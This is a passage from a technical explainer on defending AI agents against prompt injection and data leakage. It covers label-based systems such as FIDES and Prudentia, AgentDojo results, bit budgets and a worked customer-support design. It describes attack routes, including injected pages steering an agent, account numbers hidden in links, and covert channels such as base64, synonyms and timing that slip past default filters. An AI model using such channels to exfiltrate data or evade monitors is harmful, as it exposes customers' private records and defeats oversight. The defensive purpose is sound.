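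If the agent read every result directly, a single web page would make its whole context untrusted and block most later actions. FIDES therefore stores such results in variables. The planning model receives only a variable's name, which it can pass to another tool or to a quarantined model. It can also open the variable, but then its context takes on the variable's labels. A developer can exempt very short answers, such as a yes or no, which carries at most one bit. The number of exempt answers must be limited because the bits add up.

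Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, now an old model. An ordinary agent carried out 152 injected tasks, FIDES without policy checks carried out 21, and FIDES with them carried out none. These counts exclude cases that the researchers judged by hand not to be real attacks. The researchers had labelled every field that the benchmark's attacks used as untrusted, so the result of zero depends on correct labels.

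The share of ordinary tasks that each agent completed shows the cost:

| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75% | 70% | 99% | 93% |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 37% | 73% | 38% | 20% |
| FIDES with label checks | 59% | 41% | 53% | 48% |

Some of these failures are unavoidable under the policy. Many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy forbids when the file is untrusted. Others came from GPT-4o's mistakes with variables. With the reasoning model o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%.

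FIDES controls the data in a call but not what an observer can infer from the order of calls, their timing or the length of network packets. Costa and colleagues accept this because a stricter rule would forbid almost any public action after the agent had read something private. Garby and colleagues object that such exceptions are hard to audit, because nobody can tell from a single run whether one was harmless.

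Their own system runs agents in a small programming language with machine-checked proofs about how labels spread. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 runs. The agent completed about as many ordinary tasks as CaMeL running without its policy checks. The proofs don't rule out leaking information through whether a program finishes, so the application has to limit repeated runs.

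Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, measured the cost of labels differently. Many products ask a person to approve every important action, so they counted how many approvals labels could save. They also built a successor to FIDES, called Prudentia, whose planning model knows the labels and policies and can plan around them. With the model o3-mini on AgentDojo, the agents compared as follows:

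| Agent | Tasks completed without any approval | Approvals needed over all completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, approval for every important action | 24.3% | 48.2 |
| Ordinary agent with labels | 35.5% | 32.4 |
| FIDES | 50.1% | 18.8 |
| Prudentia | 59.1% | About 17 |

By this measure, labels make an agent more useful, since people have fewer requests to answer and may read each one more carefully. Prudentia needed only slightly fewer approvals than FIDES here, but the gap was larger with o4-mini, where Prudentia needed 19.2 and FIDES 36.8. On another benchmark with simulated Reddit and GitLab sites, no attack succeeded against Prudentia and it needed no approvals. The tasks there were only to comment or upvote, so the agent never had to open untrusted text.

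Prudentia can also ask the user to declare a piece of data trustworthy. For an email with ten tasks, this replaces ten approvals with one. But one careless click then lets a malicious email influence all ten actions. Kolluri and colleagues assumed that people would stop every malicious action, so their results don't include such mistakes.

### Limiting the rate in bits

If some leakage is unavoidable, the application can limit its rate. The software that Metere tested in May 2026 gives each destination a budget in bits. It estimates how much hidden data a message could carry and subtracts this from the budget, which refills at a steady rate. When the budget runs out, the software delays or cancels further suspicious messages.

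If a budget holds *B* bits and refills at *r* bits per hour, a destination can receive at most *B* + *rt* bits in *t* hours. With a budget of 8 bits and a refill of one bit per hour, an account number of 29.9 bits would take about 22 hours to leak. An attacker who controls four destinations could receive it immediately, because each destination has its own 8-bit budget. A budget per destination therefore works best with an allow-list, and a total budget for each secret would be safer still.

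The limit holds only if the software never underestimates how much information a message carries. A scanner that looks for unusual text might miss information encoded in a choice between two ordinary wordings. It can also overestimate, because a legitimate attachment or random order number looks much like hidden data.

The software deals with some hidden channels by rewriting messages. Its ten stages include removing invisible characters, replacing look-alike letters, putting data fields in a standard order, standardising word choices and controlling when messages leave. By default, only the stages least likely to damage a legitimate message make changes. Most of the others just record what they would have done.

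Metere measured the leakage through each channel and found an average reduction of 60.2% with the default settings and 100% with every stage enforced. The default average is a poor guide to security because an attacker can choose a channel that still leaks. With the default settings, invisible characters, look-alike letters and field order carried nothing, but base64, spacing, punctuation and synonyms still carried their full message. The software flagged these messages every time, which helps only if someone acts on the warning soon enough.

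The 100% result also warrants caution because Metere works for Enclawed, the company that sells the software, and chose and wrote the 15 encoders used across text, images and sound. A result of zero for these encoders doesn't rule out a leak through another one. Each text result comes from 20 trials, and the test leaves out the stage in which another model rephrases the message.

Timing needs a separate defense. Rounding the sending times left about a fifth of the timing channel open, whereas releasing messages at a constant rate closed it. The constant rate delays messages, which a person waiting for a reply will notice. Even with a constant rate, the attacker can learn one bit from whether the agent sends a message at all.

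### Applying the limits to the support assistant

The company can add these measures one at a time and work out what can still leak after each one. Before it adds any, a single request can send the whole customer record to the page's author.

First, the company limits where the tools can send data. The post tool can reach only the company's own account in the ticketing system. The application's code takes the page address from the employee's request, refuses redirects to other sites, and turns off images in summaries. The page's author can no longer receive the record automatically, but the model could still hide it in a link for the employee to click.

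Next, the company separates the planner from the reader, so that only the planner sees the record and only the reader sees the page. The reader's summary therefore can't contain a link with the account number in it. The planner could still put too much of the record into a ticket, which the ticketing supplier can read.

To limit leaks through tickets, each item has a label listing who or what may read it. The account number's label lists the ticketing system, but the customer's email address is for staff only. If the model copies the email address into a ticket, the application blocks the call. The company also allows only one fetch per task and a fixed number of tickets per hour.

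The following limits come from the design, not from trials, and assume that the software works correctly:

| Measures in force | What the page's author could receive | What the ticketing supplier could receive |
|---|---|---|
| None | Whole record, in one request | Whole record, in one ticket |
| Fixed destinations and no images | Whole record, if the employee clicks a link; also the number and timing of fetches | Whole record, in one ticket |
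| Planner and reader added | Number and timing of fetches | Whole record, in one ticket |
| Labels added | Number and timing of fetches | Only items labelled for the ticketing system |
| Rate limits added | Whether and when one fetch took place | The same items, for fewer customers per hour |

The company's code can fetch the page as soon as the employee submits the request, so that whether and when the page is fetched don't depend on the record. This removes most of the last leak to the page's author.

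The tester should repeat the earlier attack trials. No private item should reach the recorder that stands in for the author's server. If even one does, the software has a fault. The most useful new trials cover cases where the program might not match the design, such as redirects, servers with similar names, tools added later, and what the model does after a refusal. The tester should also rerun the ordinary tasks and report how many the assistant completes and how many approvals it needs.

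Data could still leak in several ways. The model's provider receives the record, and the logging supplier receives the ticket's contents unless the company applies the same labels to the logs. If an employee asks the assistant to compare the page with the record, one model has to read both, so the result needs a staff-only label and no working links. An employee can also send the record out by hand. The page's author can still influence the summary, and might use it to tell the employee that the customer wants a copy of the record sent to a new email address.
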